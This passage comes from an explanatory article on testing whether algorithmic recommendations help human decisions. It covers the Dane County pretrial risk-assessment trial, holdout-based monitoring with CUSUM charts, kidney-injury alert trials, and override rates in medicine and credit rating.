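The rise in agreement, from about 70% to 75.5%, has a standard error of 2.0 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. The judge set cash bail about as often in shown cases (25.6%) as in hidden ones (25.2%), but the printout changed who got it. Showing the recommendation raised the use of bail from 43% to 52% when the instrument recommended bail, and lowered it from 15% to 11% when the instrument recommended a signature bond.

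If those swaps had been good, fewer of the people released on signature bonds would have gone on to offend. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the misclassification rate, false negatives or false positives. The result was the same for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, and held among men, women, white and non-white arrestees.

Their description of these estimates as relatively precise needs a caveat. If a quarter of those released committed a new crime, a rough calculation from the counts puts the standard error of the difference in misclassification rates at about 3.5 percentage points. The study could easily have missed a five-point gain, as large as the one in the benefits office. The interim data are good evidence that the printout changed decisions, but weaker evidence that it did not improve them.

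The comparison with the score acting alone worked better here than it would for the benefits office, because most disagreements were of the visible kind. In hidden cases, the judge gave a signature bond 195 times when the undisclosed recommendation was bail, and imposed bail only 89 times when it was a signature bond. The score alone would have produced substantially more false positives (unnecessary bail). False negatives generally didn't differ significantly.

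Whether this makes the score worse overall depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted. For new crimes, the judge was clearly preferable only if an unnecessary bail order counted at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a crime. The 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives a threshold of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. Below these thresholds the data don't show which is better, though the score alone was not found preferable at any weight from 0.01 to 100. At equal weights, the judge was therefore clearly preferable for violent crime but not for new crime in general. The article's statement that the score is less accurate than the judge needs that qualification.

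Ben-Michael and colleagues also ran the same files through Llama 3, a language model since superseded, and found that it too would have ordered more unnecessary bail than the judge. They then looked for cases where showing the assessment helps. The best simple rule was to show it only for people with the violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two risks. This lowered the misclassification rate by just one percentage point compared with never showing the assessment.

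### The final results

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) have since reported results from the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, covering all 30 months of hearings with two years of follow-up. Decisions again moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the assessment, compared with 58% when she didn't. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

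New criminal activity followed in 28% of shown cases and 27% of hidden ones, and violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly. Danser and colleagues conclude that the tool "simply had no effect", which is a slightly stronger claim than non-significant differences can support.

They offer two explanations, both as best guesses. One is that the score doesn't sort people well by risk in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. But that comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail. Commissioners may have kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, which would make the score look weaker than it is.

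The other explanation is that bail deters hardly anyone. By their estimate, only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not under a condition such as low cash bail. If so, even perfect advice about bail could do little to reduce crime.

Weak deterrence can explain flat crime figures, but not the flat misclassification rate in the interim analysis. That rate depends only on what people would do on a signature bond. A better-informed judge could have improved it by sparing harmless people from bail, whether or not bail deters anyone. If the interim result doesn't just reflect a lack of statistical power, it suggests a problem with the score or with how the judge used it. The 2025 article relies on the interim sample, about 40% of the enrolled cases, even though it appeared roughly twenty months after the final summary. Its error analysis is worth repeating on the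 full data.

Dane County stopped randomising before it had the results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the county would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the results in January 2024, according to its *2024 Year in Review*. For four years the county gave every commissioner the tool without knowing whether it helped, and with no hidden cases left for comparison, it could not tell whether the tool's effect changed.

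### Objections to the Wisconsin evidence

The interim analysis covers a single judge. The proof holds for one decision-maker, but the result may not carry over to other courts because judges respond to scores differently. Even a good score will have little effect on a judge who distrusts scores, while a judge who defers to them will be strongly affected by a bad one. The final summary covers more than one commissioner but pools their decisions, so readers can't tell how much the commissioners differed.

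One year of follow-up is also short. If someone offends in the fifteenth month, their release is recorded as a correct decision when it was a false negative. The final trial largely answers this objection for crime and missed court dates, but not for the misclassification rate, which has so far been calculated from the shorter data.

Single-blinding may not have held in every hearing. In shown cases, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer also had access to the assessment. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing at which the commissioner called the case close and said in front of the defendant that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". PBS Wisconsin dates a photograph of that commissioner's hearings to 25 May 2018, so this hearing probably fell within the trial. The remark breaks the assumption only if hearing it changed what the defendant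 did afterwards, perhaps because he felt that the system had trusted him. That seems a small worry in a bail hearing, but it would be a larger one in the benefits office, where such a remark could discourage a claimant from appealing.

The choice of weight matters more. In the benefits office, showing the recommendation reduces both kinds of error, so it is an improvement whatever weight each error is given. Suppose instead that it had prevented 15 wrong payments per 1,000 claims but caused 10 additional wrong refusals. If the two errors are equally bad, that is a net gain of five correct decisions. If refusing an entitled person is twice as bad as paying someone who isn't entitled, it is a net loss equivalent to five wrong payments. The conclusion changes when a wrong refusal is 1.5 times as bad as a wrong payment, and the office cannot use data to decide whether its weight should be above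 or below 1.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend testing a range of weights and reporting where the conclusion changes, which at least leaves the value judgement to someone with the authority to make it.

More fundamentally, *Y*(0) alone may be the wrong standard for a correct decision. The framework counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even if they would also offend on cash bail and it would therefore prevent nothing. If cash bail would deter only 5% of arrested people from offending, most of the bail orders that the measure treats as correct are probably for people who would offend either way.

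Imai, Jiang and colleagues addressed this in the 2023 journal version of their earlier analysis of the trial. They used both potential outcomes to sort people into groups known as principal strata. Preventable cases are people who would offend only if released, risky cases would offend whatever the judge decided, and safe cases would not offend either way. They then estimated how the recommendation changed decisions within each group. This is closer to what a court would want to know, since bail can prevent an offence only in the preventable cases.

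Nobody can observe which group a person belongs to, because that would require seeing the same person both released and bailed. Estimating effects within the groups therefore requires stronger assumptions than random assignment justifies. The three groups already exclude anyone who would offend only if given bail, such as someone who loses a job while trying to raise the money, but random assignment can't show that such people don't exist.

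## Detecting model failure from the outcomes of held-out cases

By comparing shown and hidden cases, the benefits office can learn whether its model's advice improves decisions, but not whether the model still predicts well. A model's predictions can get worse when the population changes or a data feed breaks. If people acted on the predictions, comparing them with what happened can overstate or understate the model's accuracy.

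### How acting on a prediction distorts its record

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a model that predicts which hospital patients will need an unplanned readmission within 30 days. A doctor who sees a high score can book an early follow-up appointment. If the appointment prevents a readmission, the warning looks like a false alarm, just as a high QRISK3 score does when statins work.

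Excluding the treated patients doesn't fix this, because the remaining patients are mostly those the doctors thought were safe. Warnings of readmission then look less accurate than they are, and predictions of no readmission look more accurate.

The benefits office has the same problem, because it audits only the claims it pays. In the constructed example, 1,000 shown claims would give these figures.

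| Model's recommendation | Right, among all claims | Right, among claims staff paid |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 270 of 340 (79%) | 27 of 55 (49%) |
| Pay | 630 of 660 (95%) | 567 of 585 (97%) |

A manager with only the audits would think that half the recommendations to refuse were wrong, when the true share is about a fifth.

A prediction that would otherwise have been wrong can also come true because people act on it. Feng and colleagues point out that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom the model has marked as high risk. Withholding care because of a prediction can also bring about the predicted outcome, as in the earlier radiotherapy example.

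Both distortions can affect the same model at once. There is no reason to expect them to cancel out, and the record doesn't show which is larger.

### Risk with the score and risk without it

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use two functions to describe the problem. *f*(*x*) is the probability of the event for a person with characteristics *x* when no score is in use, and *g*(*x*) is the probability when a score guides decisions. Both functions can change over time. Doctors treated some patients before the score existed and would go on doing so without it, so *f*(*x*) is not the risk without any treatment.

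A score should estimate *f*, because a doctor needs to know what would happen under ordinary care before deciding whether to do more. Once the score is in use, though, scored patients' records reflect *g*.

An analyst can't infer *f* from *g*. Suppose a score puts a group's risk at 60%, but only 2% of the group go on to have the event. The records would look the same whether the score was right and treatment prevented nearly every case, or the score was badly wrong about a group that was at low risk all along.

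Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the analyst has some unusually helpful information. Suppose she knows how far a perfect score would reduce the average risk (*k*₁) and how quickly that benefit shrinks as the score becomes less accurate (*k*₂). Under their assumptions, this gives her one equation:

*k*₂ × (average squared error of the score) = *k*₁ − (average of *f* − *g*)

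The equation concerns averages over the whole population, while *f* has a separate unknown value for each kind of patient. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues construct alternative versions of *f* that also satisfy the equation.

Held-out cases matter most when someone retrains the model. One example is ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. The figures here are somewhat exaggerated for illustration. Women with certain characteristics have a 60% risk under ordinary care, in which some already take aspirin. Once the score identifies them, nearly all get aspirin, and their risk falls to 2%. An analyst then refits the score to the new records, and it now gives women like these a 2% risk. Doctors are reassured and prescribe less aspirin than they would have with no score at all. The women's risk rises to 70%, ten percentage points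 higher than before the score was introduced.

A better original score makes this worse, because it prevents more events, which widens the gap between *f* and *g*. Retraining on cases the score has influenced causes harm even if the population hasn't changed. When the population is stable, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend either leaving the score unchanged or updating it from a holdout.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues discuss a workaround that some of them used for a score predicting emergency hospital admissions across most of the Scottish population. General practitioners were already using the third version, so its effects were present in the data for the fourth. The team refitted the score to those data, then gave each patient the higher of the old and refitted scores. This guards against underestimating risk, but it can send care to people who don't need it. Repeating it at every update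 would push the scores further upwards. They consider it the best option they had at the time but not viable in the long term.

Retraining on hidden cases avoids the problem because their outcomes reflect *f*. This works directly for outcomes known in every case, such as pre-eclampsia. In the benefits office, the model does not influence hidden claims, but the outcomes of refused claims are still missing.

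### Why scored but untreated people are no substitute

Patients who received a score but no treatment are no substitute for patients whose scores are withheld. They are not a random sample, and their outcomes show the risk without aspirin, whereas *f* is the risk under ordinary care, in which some women take it.

Recording every treatment doesn't solve this either. Suppose two women have identical files, and the doctor gives aspirin to one because she looks unwell. The other woman's outcome is then a poor guide to the first woman's risk, because they differed in a way the file doesn't show. If doctors instead treated everyone above a fixed score, there would be no untreated patients above that score to learn from.

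If some doctors chose not to use the score, their patients could form a natural holdout. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues would accept these patients as a comparison group, provided that both the patients and the doctors were typical. That condition seems hard to meet, because doctors who reject a score may well differ from other doctors in experience or in the patients they see.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, are more optimistic about relying on untreated patients, but only for detecting a change in the model's performance, which doesn't require knowing everyone's true risk. They prove that untreated patients are enough for this if either of two conditions holds.

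- **No unrecorded reasons for treatment.** Among patients with the same score and the same recorded characteristics, treatment is unrelated to the risk they would face without it.
- **Constant selection.** Doctors may act on unrecorded information, but the resulting gap between untreated patients and all patients stays the same over time.

If selection stays constant, the gap in event rates between untreated patients and all patients with the same score cancels out when the hospital compares this year with last year. For example, untreated patients with a 20% score might have an event rate five points below that of everyone with that score in both years, which leaves the change between years unaffected.

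The gap will change if doctors come to trust the model more or less. In one simulation, doctors began to rely more on their own unrecorded information at the moment the model failed, and the power to detect the failure fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues think this timing is unlikely because the doctors would have to know when the model had failed.

A randomised holdout makes it easier to defend the assumption that selection stays constant. Staff who can't see a recommendation can't change how they respond to it, although they may still change how they work for other reasons. This matters to the benefits office because, even in the group where recommendations are hidden, it has audit results only for claims that staff chose to pay.

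### Monitoring hidden cases

The office could monitor its model in five steps.

1. **Wait for the outcome.** The office adds a hidden claim to the analysis only when its audit is complete, and files it under the month of the decision.
2. **Set a baseline.** It uses an early period, when it has good reason to think the model works, to find the normal rate of error.
3. **Check calibration.** A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Of the hidden cases with a silent score of 30%, about 30% should have the event.
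4. **Check discrimination.** This is the model's ability to rank cases. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher score than one without it. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.
5. **Keep a running chart.** The office adds up small departures from the baseline and investigates when the total passes a limit chosen in advance.

Calibration and discrimination need separate checks. If everyone's risk doubled, the model could still rank people perfectly, but every probability it gave would be half the correct value.

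The usual running chart is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which is useful because a slow decline may never produce one alarming month. In its simplest form, the office updates a total *C* every month:

*C* this month = the larger of 0 and (*C* last month + *x* − *r*)

Here *x* is the number of errors found that month, and *r* is a reference value somewhat above the normal number. The total *C* stays near zero while the model works and climbs when errors become more common. The office raises an alarm when *C* exceeds a limit *h*.

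Suppose the benefits office has 1,000 hidden claims a month. Staff pay 510 claims that the model would also pay, and audits normally find that 6 of these claimants were not entitled. The office wants to know if that number doubles to 12, so it sets *r* at 9, halfway between 6 and 12, and *h* at 5. In month 4 a data feed breaks, and the model starts recommending payment for 20% of unentitled claimants instead of 10%.

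| Month | Wrong "pay" recommendations found | Minus 9 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | +2 | 3 |
| 5 | 13 | +4 | 7 (alarm) |

If the counts vary only by chance, these settings give about a 3% risk of a false alarm in a year and take an average of two to three months to detect a doubling. A lower limit would detect the fault sooner but cause more false alarms. Completing the audits adds to the detection time.

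The chart counts errors in the recommendations that were hidden from staff. It does not count staff errors, because staff never saw the faulty advice on those claims and would make as many mistakes as before.

### Why shown cases can hide a failure

The errors the office finds in shown claims depend on how staff respond to the advice as well as on the model. This makes shown claims less suitable for monitoring the model, even though the office will usually have many more of them than hidden ones.

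Suppose the model wrongly recommends refusing 70 entitled people per 1,000 claims. In shown cases, staff override 40% of these recommendations, so audits reveal 28 of the errors and the other 42 people lose their benefit. If a fault doubles the wrong recommendations to 140 while staff become less careful and override only 20%, audits still reveal 28 errors, but 112 people lose their benefit. In hidden cases, unaided staff pay 80% of entitled claimants whatever the model recommends, so the errors found there would double from 56 to 112.

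In 2022 simulations, Feng and colleagues monitored a model using only untreated patients. They compared doctors who ignored the model, doctors who treated patients at a rate equal to the predicted risk, and doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and nearly no one below it. When risk rose mainly among high-risk patients, heavy trust in the model substantially delayed the alarm, because the patients whose risk had changed most were treated and therefore not monitored. When risk shifted equally at both ends of the scale, trust made little difference. Feng and colleagues mention randomly giving some patients no recommendation, where this is ethical, as a possible way to detect failures among people likely to be treated.

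### Can an office monitor its model without randomising?

The 2023 paper by Feng and colleagues gives some reason to think so. They compared three standards for the readmission model. The loosest requires the average accuracy of the model's yes and no predictions to stay above a threshold, and the next applies the same test within chosen subgroups. The strictest requires that the predicted risks not be too extreme for any subgroup. They tested each standard twice, once with doctors free to choose the treatment and once with treatment partly randomised. Partly randomising treatment is a stronger intervention than hiding a score.

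In the simulations, the model's performance dropped suddenly at the 500th patient, and each chart had a 10% limit on false alarms over 4,000 patients. A chart that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect the drop when risk changed for everyone, partly because putting the model into use had already lowered its apparent accuracy, but it was among the slowest in other scenarios. The strictest standard detected failures most reliably. Randomising treatment helped when the change affected patients who got the follow-up appointment, but slowed detection when it affected those who didn't, because randomisation left fewer of them. Feng and colleagues conclude that applying the strictest standard to ordinary unrandomised records would be a reasonable choice for this model.

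The conclusion depends on the assumption that doctors have no unrecorded reasons for treating one patient and not another. The main simulations satisfy this assumption by design, but a hospital cannot check it in its own records. The assumption seems particularly doubtful for caseworkers who interview claimants. The strictest standard can also set off an alarm because of a very small subgroup, or because the model was never well calibrated.

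Randomisation also helps find the cause of a change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative predictions, lists a method called CB-PDD that tries to determine whether the model or something external caused a shift in the data. An office with a holdout can test this more directly. A change in outcomes across both shown and hidden cases probably has an external cause, such as a recession, while a change only in shown cases probably comes from the model or how staff use it.

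### What an alarm does and does not establish

Feng and colleagues tested their 2022 method on old hospital records of nausea and vomiting after surgery in 2,434 patients. They trained a model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 and then stopped updating it. They used the first 200 patients as the baseline and began monitoring in mid-December 2019, with false alarms capped at 20%. The monitoring chart started to rise in May 2020 and crossed its limit late that year.

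This delay of several months shows that an alarm may not be immediate. The chart also didn't identify the cause. The anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and exposure to the virus had affected many patients' health. Any of these could explain the alarm, so someone would have had to investigate.

They then repeated the exercise with a model that they retrained after every 10 patients. No alarm followed, and the AUC recovered from 0.59 to 0.63. An AUC of 0.63 is still poor, so a model can perform poorly without triggering a calibration alarm.

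Retraining can also hide a problem from the monitor. In simulations with a large shift, it delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients. With a small shift, fewer than half of the runs produced an alarm, often because retraining had already corrected the model, which is fine if the correction is real. To keep the check independent, Feng and colleagues used 40% of patients for retraining and the other 60% for monitoring. The benefits office would need to split its hidden claims in the same way, so it would need more of them. Disagreement between staff and the silent recommendation can give an earlier signal because it doesn't depend on outcomes.

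### Letting refused cases through

Hiding a recommendation doesn't reveal what would have happened to people whom staff refused. To learn that, an organisation needs a different kind of holdout, in which it accepts a small random share of the cases it would normally refuse and records their outcomes.

A lender could approve a few of the applicants its model rejects and see who repays. A payment company could let through some transactions that its model would block and see whether the cardholders report fraud. A tax authority instead lacks outcomes for the returns its model does not flag, so it can audit some of those at random. The US Internal Revenue Service has long audited random samples of returns through its National Research Program.

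Suppose staff in the benefits office see the recommendation on all 10,000 claims in a month and refuse 3,600. After each refusal, the software randomly decides whether to select the claim for payment and a full audit. It selects 5% of the refused claims, or 180. If 53 of these claimants turn out to be entitled, each represents 20 refused claimants, so the office can estimate that staff wrongly refused about 1,060 people. Allowing for chance, the range is roughly 800 to 1,300. (The true number in the example is 1,050.) Adding the 450 wrong payments gives about 1,500 mistakes, a total that the comparison of shown and hidden cases could not provide.

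In this case, the holdout leads to about 127 payments to people who weren't entitled to them. The benefits office could avoid most of these payments by investigating the 180 claims before paying them. A lender can't do the same, because it has to make a loan to find out whether the borrower will repay it.

The share let through can differ between types of claim, as it can when hiding recommendations. If the office lets through 10% of small claims and 1% of large ones, it counts each small claim 10 times and each large claim 100 times. One unusual large claim could then shift the whole estimate. Feng and colleagues use the same weighting when they randomise treatment.

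The random draw should come after the caseworker's decision, so that she can't adjust her decision to it. Random acceptance lets an office find out how many refusals were wrong, but not whether staff would have made fewer mistakes without the model, so it shouldn't replace hiding recommendations.

### When the prediction is right but the tool does not help

An organisation can tell a failing model from a harmful tool by comparing predictions with outcomes in hidden cases, and then comparing outcomes between shown and hidden cases. Two large trials of hospital alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, show why it needs both comparisons.

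In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested an alert that told doctors their patient had acute kidney injury. The trial took place in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven system, four of them teaching hospitals. The alert software applied a rule to changes in creatinine, a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys fail. According to the trial's data page, *Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020), the software itself identified the 6,030 patients and randomised them. Patients in both groups had therefore met the same rule, whether or not a doctor saw an alert.

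The alerts made no clear difference overall. According to the NHS's summary of *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, 21.3% of patients with an alert and 20.9% of those without one got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

In the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without, according to Physician's Weekly. Wilson told Medical Xpress, in *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), that there was no one clear culprit, but that doctors might have given too much intravenous fluid or been distracted. Chance may account for part of the gap, since it comes from one subgroup in a trial with no overall effect. Still, seven extra deaths per 100 patients is too many to dismiss, and a hospital group that looked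 only at the average across its hospitals would have missed the difference.

A better detection rule might not have prevented those deaths, because the patients did meet the definition of kidney injury. If the alert caused the deaths, the fault was in how doctors responded to it.

The 2023 trial by Wilson and colleagues tested an alert that gave more specific advice, prompting doctors to stop drugs that might worsen kidney injury. The trial covered 5,060 patients with kidney injury in four hospitals, all taking at least one of three types of such drugs. Only nine entered the trial on a blood result that the laboratory later corrected to below the threshold, so false detections of that kind were rare.

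The alerts led doctors to stop the drugs more often. Within 24 hours, they had stopped at least one for 61.1% of patients with an alert and 55.9% of those without. Worsening, dialysis or death occurred in 23.1% of patients with an alert and 25.3% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

The results for each type of drug show how loosely a change in decisions can be connected to a change in outcomes.

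| Type of drug | Stopped, with alert | Stopped, without | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | 82% | 79% | None found |
| Certain blood-pressure drugs | 71% | 62% | None found |
| Proton pump inhibitors (for stomach acid) | 22% | 17% | Fewer bad outcomes: 27% against 31% |

For the blood-pressure drugs, the alert clearly changed what doctors did, but patients did no better. For proton pump inhibitors, patients did benefit, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that stopping the drug accounted for only about 11% of the benefit, with a wide margin of error. The alert may have prompted other useful care, or the benefit may be due to chance. The alert's effect also differed between the four hospitals (*p* = 0.03), which is another reason for the benefits office to examine its branches separately if it has enough cases.

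Other studies had mixed results. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury and more dialysis, but not with fewer deaths. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies reported better patient outcomes, while three randomised trials suggested less benefit and possibly some harm.

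The 2023 trial also shows why a hospital needs a control group. In the alert group, 23.1% of patients had one of the bad outcomes, and the rate was even higher in the control group. Among 1,074 earlier patients who would have qualified, the rate was 16.8%. It probably rose because the trial ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, when patients arrived sicker. Without a control group, a hospital might have concluded that the alert was harming patients.

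## Overrides and disagreement as a warning of malfunction

The benefits office must wait for audits to compare its model with outcomes, but it knows on the day of each decision whether the caseworker agreed with the model. If the model starts making mistakes that a caseworker would notice, disagreements should increase within days.

Suppose the office hides the model's recommendation on 250 claims a week, and staff normally disagree with it on 65 of them. If the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, they would disagree on 95. Chance typically moves the weekly count by about seven, so a rise of 30 would stand out in the first week, long before a running chart of audited errors could reveal the fall in accuracy.

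Small faults are harder to detect this way. The broken data feed in the previous section lowered the model's accuracy only from 90% to 87%. That would raise disagreement from 26% to 27.8% of hidden claims, which is not much more than the monthly figure varies by chance. The office would do better to count only the claims that staff refuse and the model would pay, which would rise from 150 to 174 per 1,000. This signal would be nearly as clear as the one from the audits and would arrive sooner, but it would have more possible explanations.

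### Why the override rate is ambiguous

Most organisations show every recommendation, so the only disagreements they see are overrides. Much of the research on overrides comes from hospitals. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn about an allergy, the dose or another drug the patient takes, and the doctor can dismiss the warning. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules rather than statistical models, but their override rates are just as hard to interpret.

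Doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts in a review cited by *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46% to 96%, across 23 studies.

In many of these studies, pharmacists or doctors also read patients' charts and judged whether each override was reasonable. The share they judged reasonable ranged from 29% to 100% across studies, and from 0% to 95% for warnings about two drugs interacting. Each study had its own criteria, which probably accounts for some of the spread. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, but their agreement doesn't show that the criteria were right.

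In one of the 23 studies, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital that tracked only override rates would have treated the two kinds of alert as equally troublesome and missed that doctors were usually wrong to override the kidney alerts.

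Override rates also depend on how many alerts people receive and who receives them. Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert. A hospital's override rate could therefore rise because it added alerts or hired more physicians, even if the alerts were as accurate as before.

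The same clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. Because they already overrode nearly all of them, a fault could hardly raise the override rate. If staff at the benefits office followed nearly every recommendation, their override rate would stay near zero even when the model failed.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts overrides of clinical AI into five kinds by cause. In the benefits office, these kinds might look like this.

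| Kind of override | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The claimant mentions a change of address that is not in the file | Give the model the missing information |
| Judgement | The caseworker has the same facts and reads them differently | Check whether the model is wrong |
| Workflow | The caseworker agrees but has no time to request documents today | Leave the model alone |
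| Protocol | An office rule requires a different decision | Build the rule into the model |
| Capability | The caseworker doesn't know how to carry out the recommendation | Train the caseworker |

Mixing up the kinds of override can damage a good model. Singh and colleagues imagine 50 doctors, 35 of whom decline to start a recommended heart-failure drug because they have never prescribed it. A system that learned from the raw overrides would stop recommending the drug, even though the doctors needed training. Acceptances can also mislead, because a doctor who accepts 95% of recommendations provides little evidence about any one of them. Singh and colleagues have not yet reported a test of their scheme. Doctors don't label their overrides, so an analyst would have to infer the kind of each one.

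### A ceiling borrowed from credit rating

In a typical bank, a statistical model proposes a credit rating for each company that borrows, and a credit expert confirms or overrides it. Some groups of borrowers default so rarely that the bank has to check its model largely through the overrides. Many banks therefore investigate when the override rate passes a set limit, but it isn't obvious whether that limit should be 10% or 40%.

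Tasche (2012), in *Bounds for rating override rates*, treats overrides as corrections of wrong ratings and proposes a limit on their rate based on the model's accuracy. If experts corrected every wrong rating and no others, the override rate would equal the model's error rate, which Tasche calls the natural error rate.

To calculate it, the bank sorts its rating grades into "risky" and "safe". A grade is risky if it is more common among borrowers who later default than among those who don't. If *p* is the overall default rate, the natural error rate is:

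*ε* = *p* × (share of defaulters rated safe) + (1 − *p*) × (share of non-defaulters rated risky)

There is a shortcut when the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters both follow bell curves of equal width. The natural error rate then depends only on how well the model ranks borrowers. Tasche uses a measure called the accuracy ratio, which is a rescaled version of the AUC. In terms of the AUC, his formula is:

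*ε* = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUC of 0.75 gives a natural error rate of 32%, 0.90 gives 18% and 0.95 gives 12%. A better model should need fewer corrections, so its limit is lower.

If the observed rate is above the limit, either experts are overriding correct ratings or the model is less accurate than the bank believed. Tasche regards both as faults that the bank should fix. A rate below the limit is harder to interpret, because experts may be missing errors or the model may be better than expected. He therefore treats the natural error rate as an upper limit rather than a target.

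The 18% ceiling is loose. Suppose a model with an AUC of 0.90 rates 10,000 borrowers, of whom 1% default. It rates about 18 defaulters as safe and about 1,800 non-defaulters as risky, so nearly all the "errors" are solvent borrowers with poor ratings. But only about 4% of the borrowers rated risky default, so a company in that group that survives the year did not necessarily have the wrong rating, and no expert could have known in advance that it would survive. Tasche accepts that experts can't identify most of these errors. A bank could therefore stay well under 18% and still make many bad overrides.

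He also suggests checking whether ratings predict defaults better after the overrides than before, and whether overrides go mostly in one direction. If experts keep lowering ratings, the model may be underestimating risk. The second check needs care because some banks let experts lower ratings but not raise them.

In the benefits office, the natural error rate is 10%, the share of claims the model gets wrong. Staff override 13% of recommendations, which is above the ceiling. The warning is justified because 9 of those 13 points are overrides of correct recommendations. If the model's accuracy fell to 70%, overrides would rise to 19%. But if staff approved 98% of all recommendations, whether right or wrong, they would override 2% both before and after the failure, and the office would never get a warning.

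### Reading hidden and shown cases together

In hidden cases, the caseworker can't defer to a recommendation she hasn't seen. The disagreement rate then depends on the accuracy of the model (*m*) and the accuracy of unaided staff (*h*). If their mistakes are unrelated, as in the constructed example, it is:

hidden disagreement = *m* + *h* − 2*mh*

Suppose each claim has two possible outcomes, and staff are right on 80% of claims and make their errors independently of the model. They will then disagree with the model on 26% of claims when it is right on 90%, and on 38% when it is right on 70%. Staff need some skill for the disagreement rate to reveal this decline. If they were right only half the time, they would disagree with the model on half of claims however accurate it was.

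In shown cases, staff in the example drop half of the disagreements they would otherwise have had, so disagreement is 13% before the failure and 19% after it. (The Wisconsin judge dropped a smaller share, about a fifth on net.) The office has many more shown claims than hidden ones, so a rise of six points would be easy to detect statistically. But a change in deference can cancel the rise. If staff came to drop two thirds of their disagreements instead of half, they would override the failed model on about 13% of claims, the same rate as before the failure.

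Comparing the two groups distinguishes between many of these situations. In every row of the table except the third, disagreement starts at 26% in hidden cases and 13% in shown ones. In the third row, staff followed 98% of recommendations from the outset.

| What has happened | Hidden cases | Shown cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | 13% |
| Model fails, staff stay alert | 38% | 19% |
| Model fails, staff approve 98% of everything | 38% | 2%, as before |
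| Model fails while deference grows | 38% | about 13% |
| Model is sound, deference grows | 26% | falls, for example to 5% |
| A new rule reverses a quarter of the answers, and only staff apply it | 38% | 19% |
| Unaided staff accuracy falls from 80% to 65% | 38% | 19% |

A failed model can still do harm when staff are alert. In the second row, staff who see the recommendations are right on 75% of claims, compared with 80% for those who don't, so the advice now causes mistakes.

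The last two rows are identical to the second. After a rule change, the model might work as its developers intended and still recommend what the old rule required. The office would need to update the model, but a search for a technical fault would find nothing. If staff skills have declined, perhaps because staff have come to rely on the model, the model may need no change.

To tell whether the model has failed or staff have become less accurate, the office could fully investigate 100 of the hidden claims on which staff and the model disagree. In the example, the model would normally be right on 69 of them. It would be right on only 37 if it had failed, and on 83 if staff had become less accurate. This takes far fewer investigations than checking a random sample of all claims.

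If a policy change caused the rise in disagreement, the model would again be right on only 37 of the 100 under the new rule, so the office should also check when the rise began and whether the new rule covers the disputed claims. Policies can also change what staff do without changing the right answer. If managers told staff to pay all small claims to clear a backlog, disagreement would rise in both groups even though the model was no less accurate.

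Even in the hidden group, disagreement may not reveal a failure if staff and the model make the same mistake. Suppose the office's income feed breaks and sends the same wrong figure to the model and the caseworker's screen. The model and the caseworker may then both recommend refusal, and disagreement might not rise. Staff are most useful as a check when some of their information comes from a source the model doesn't use.

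### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

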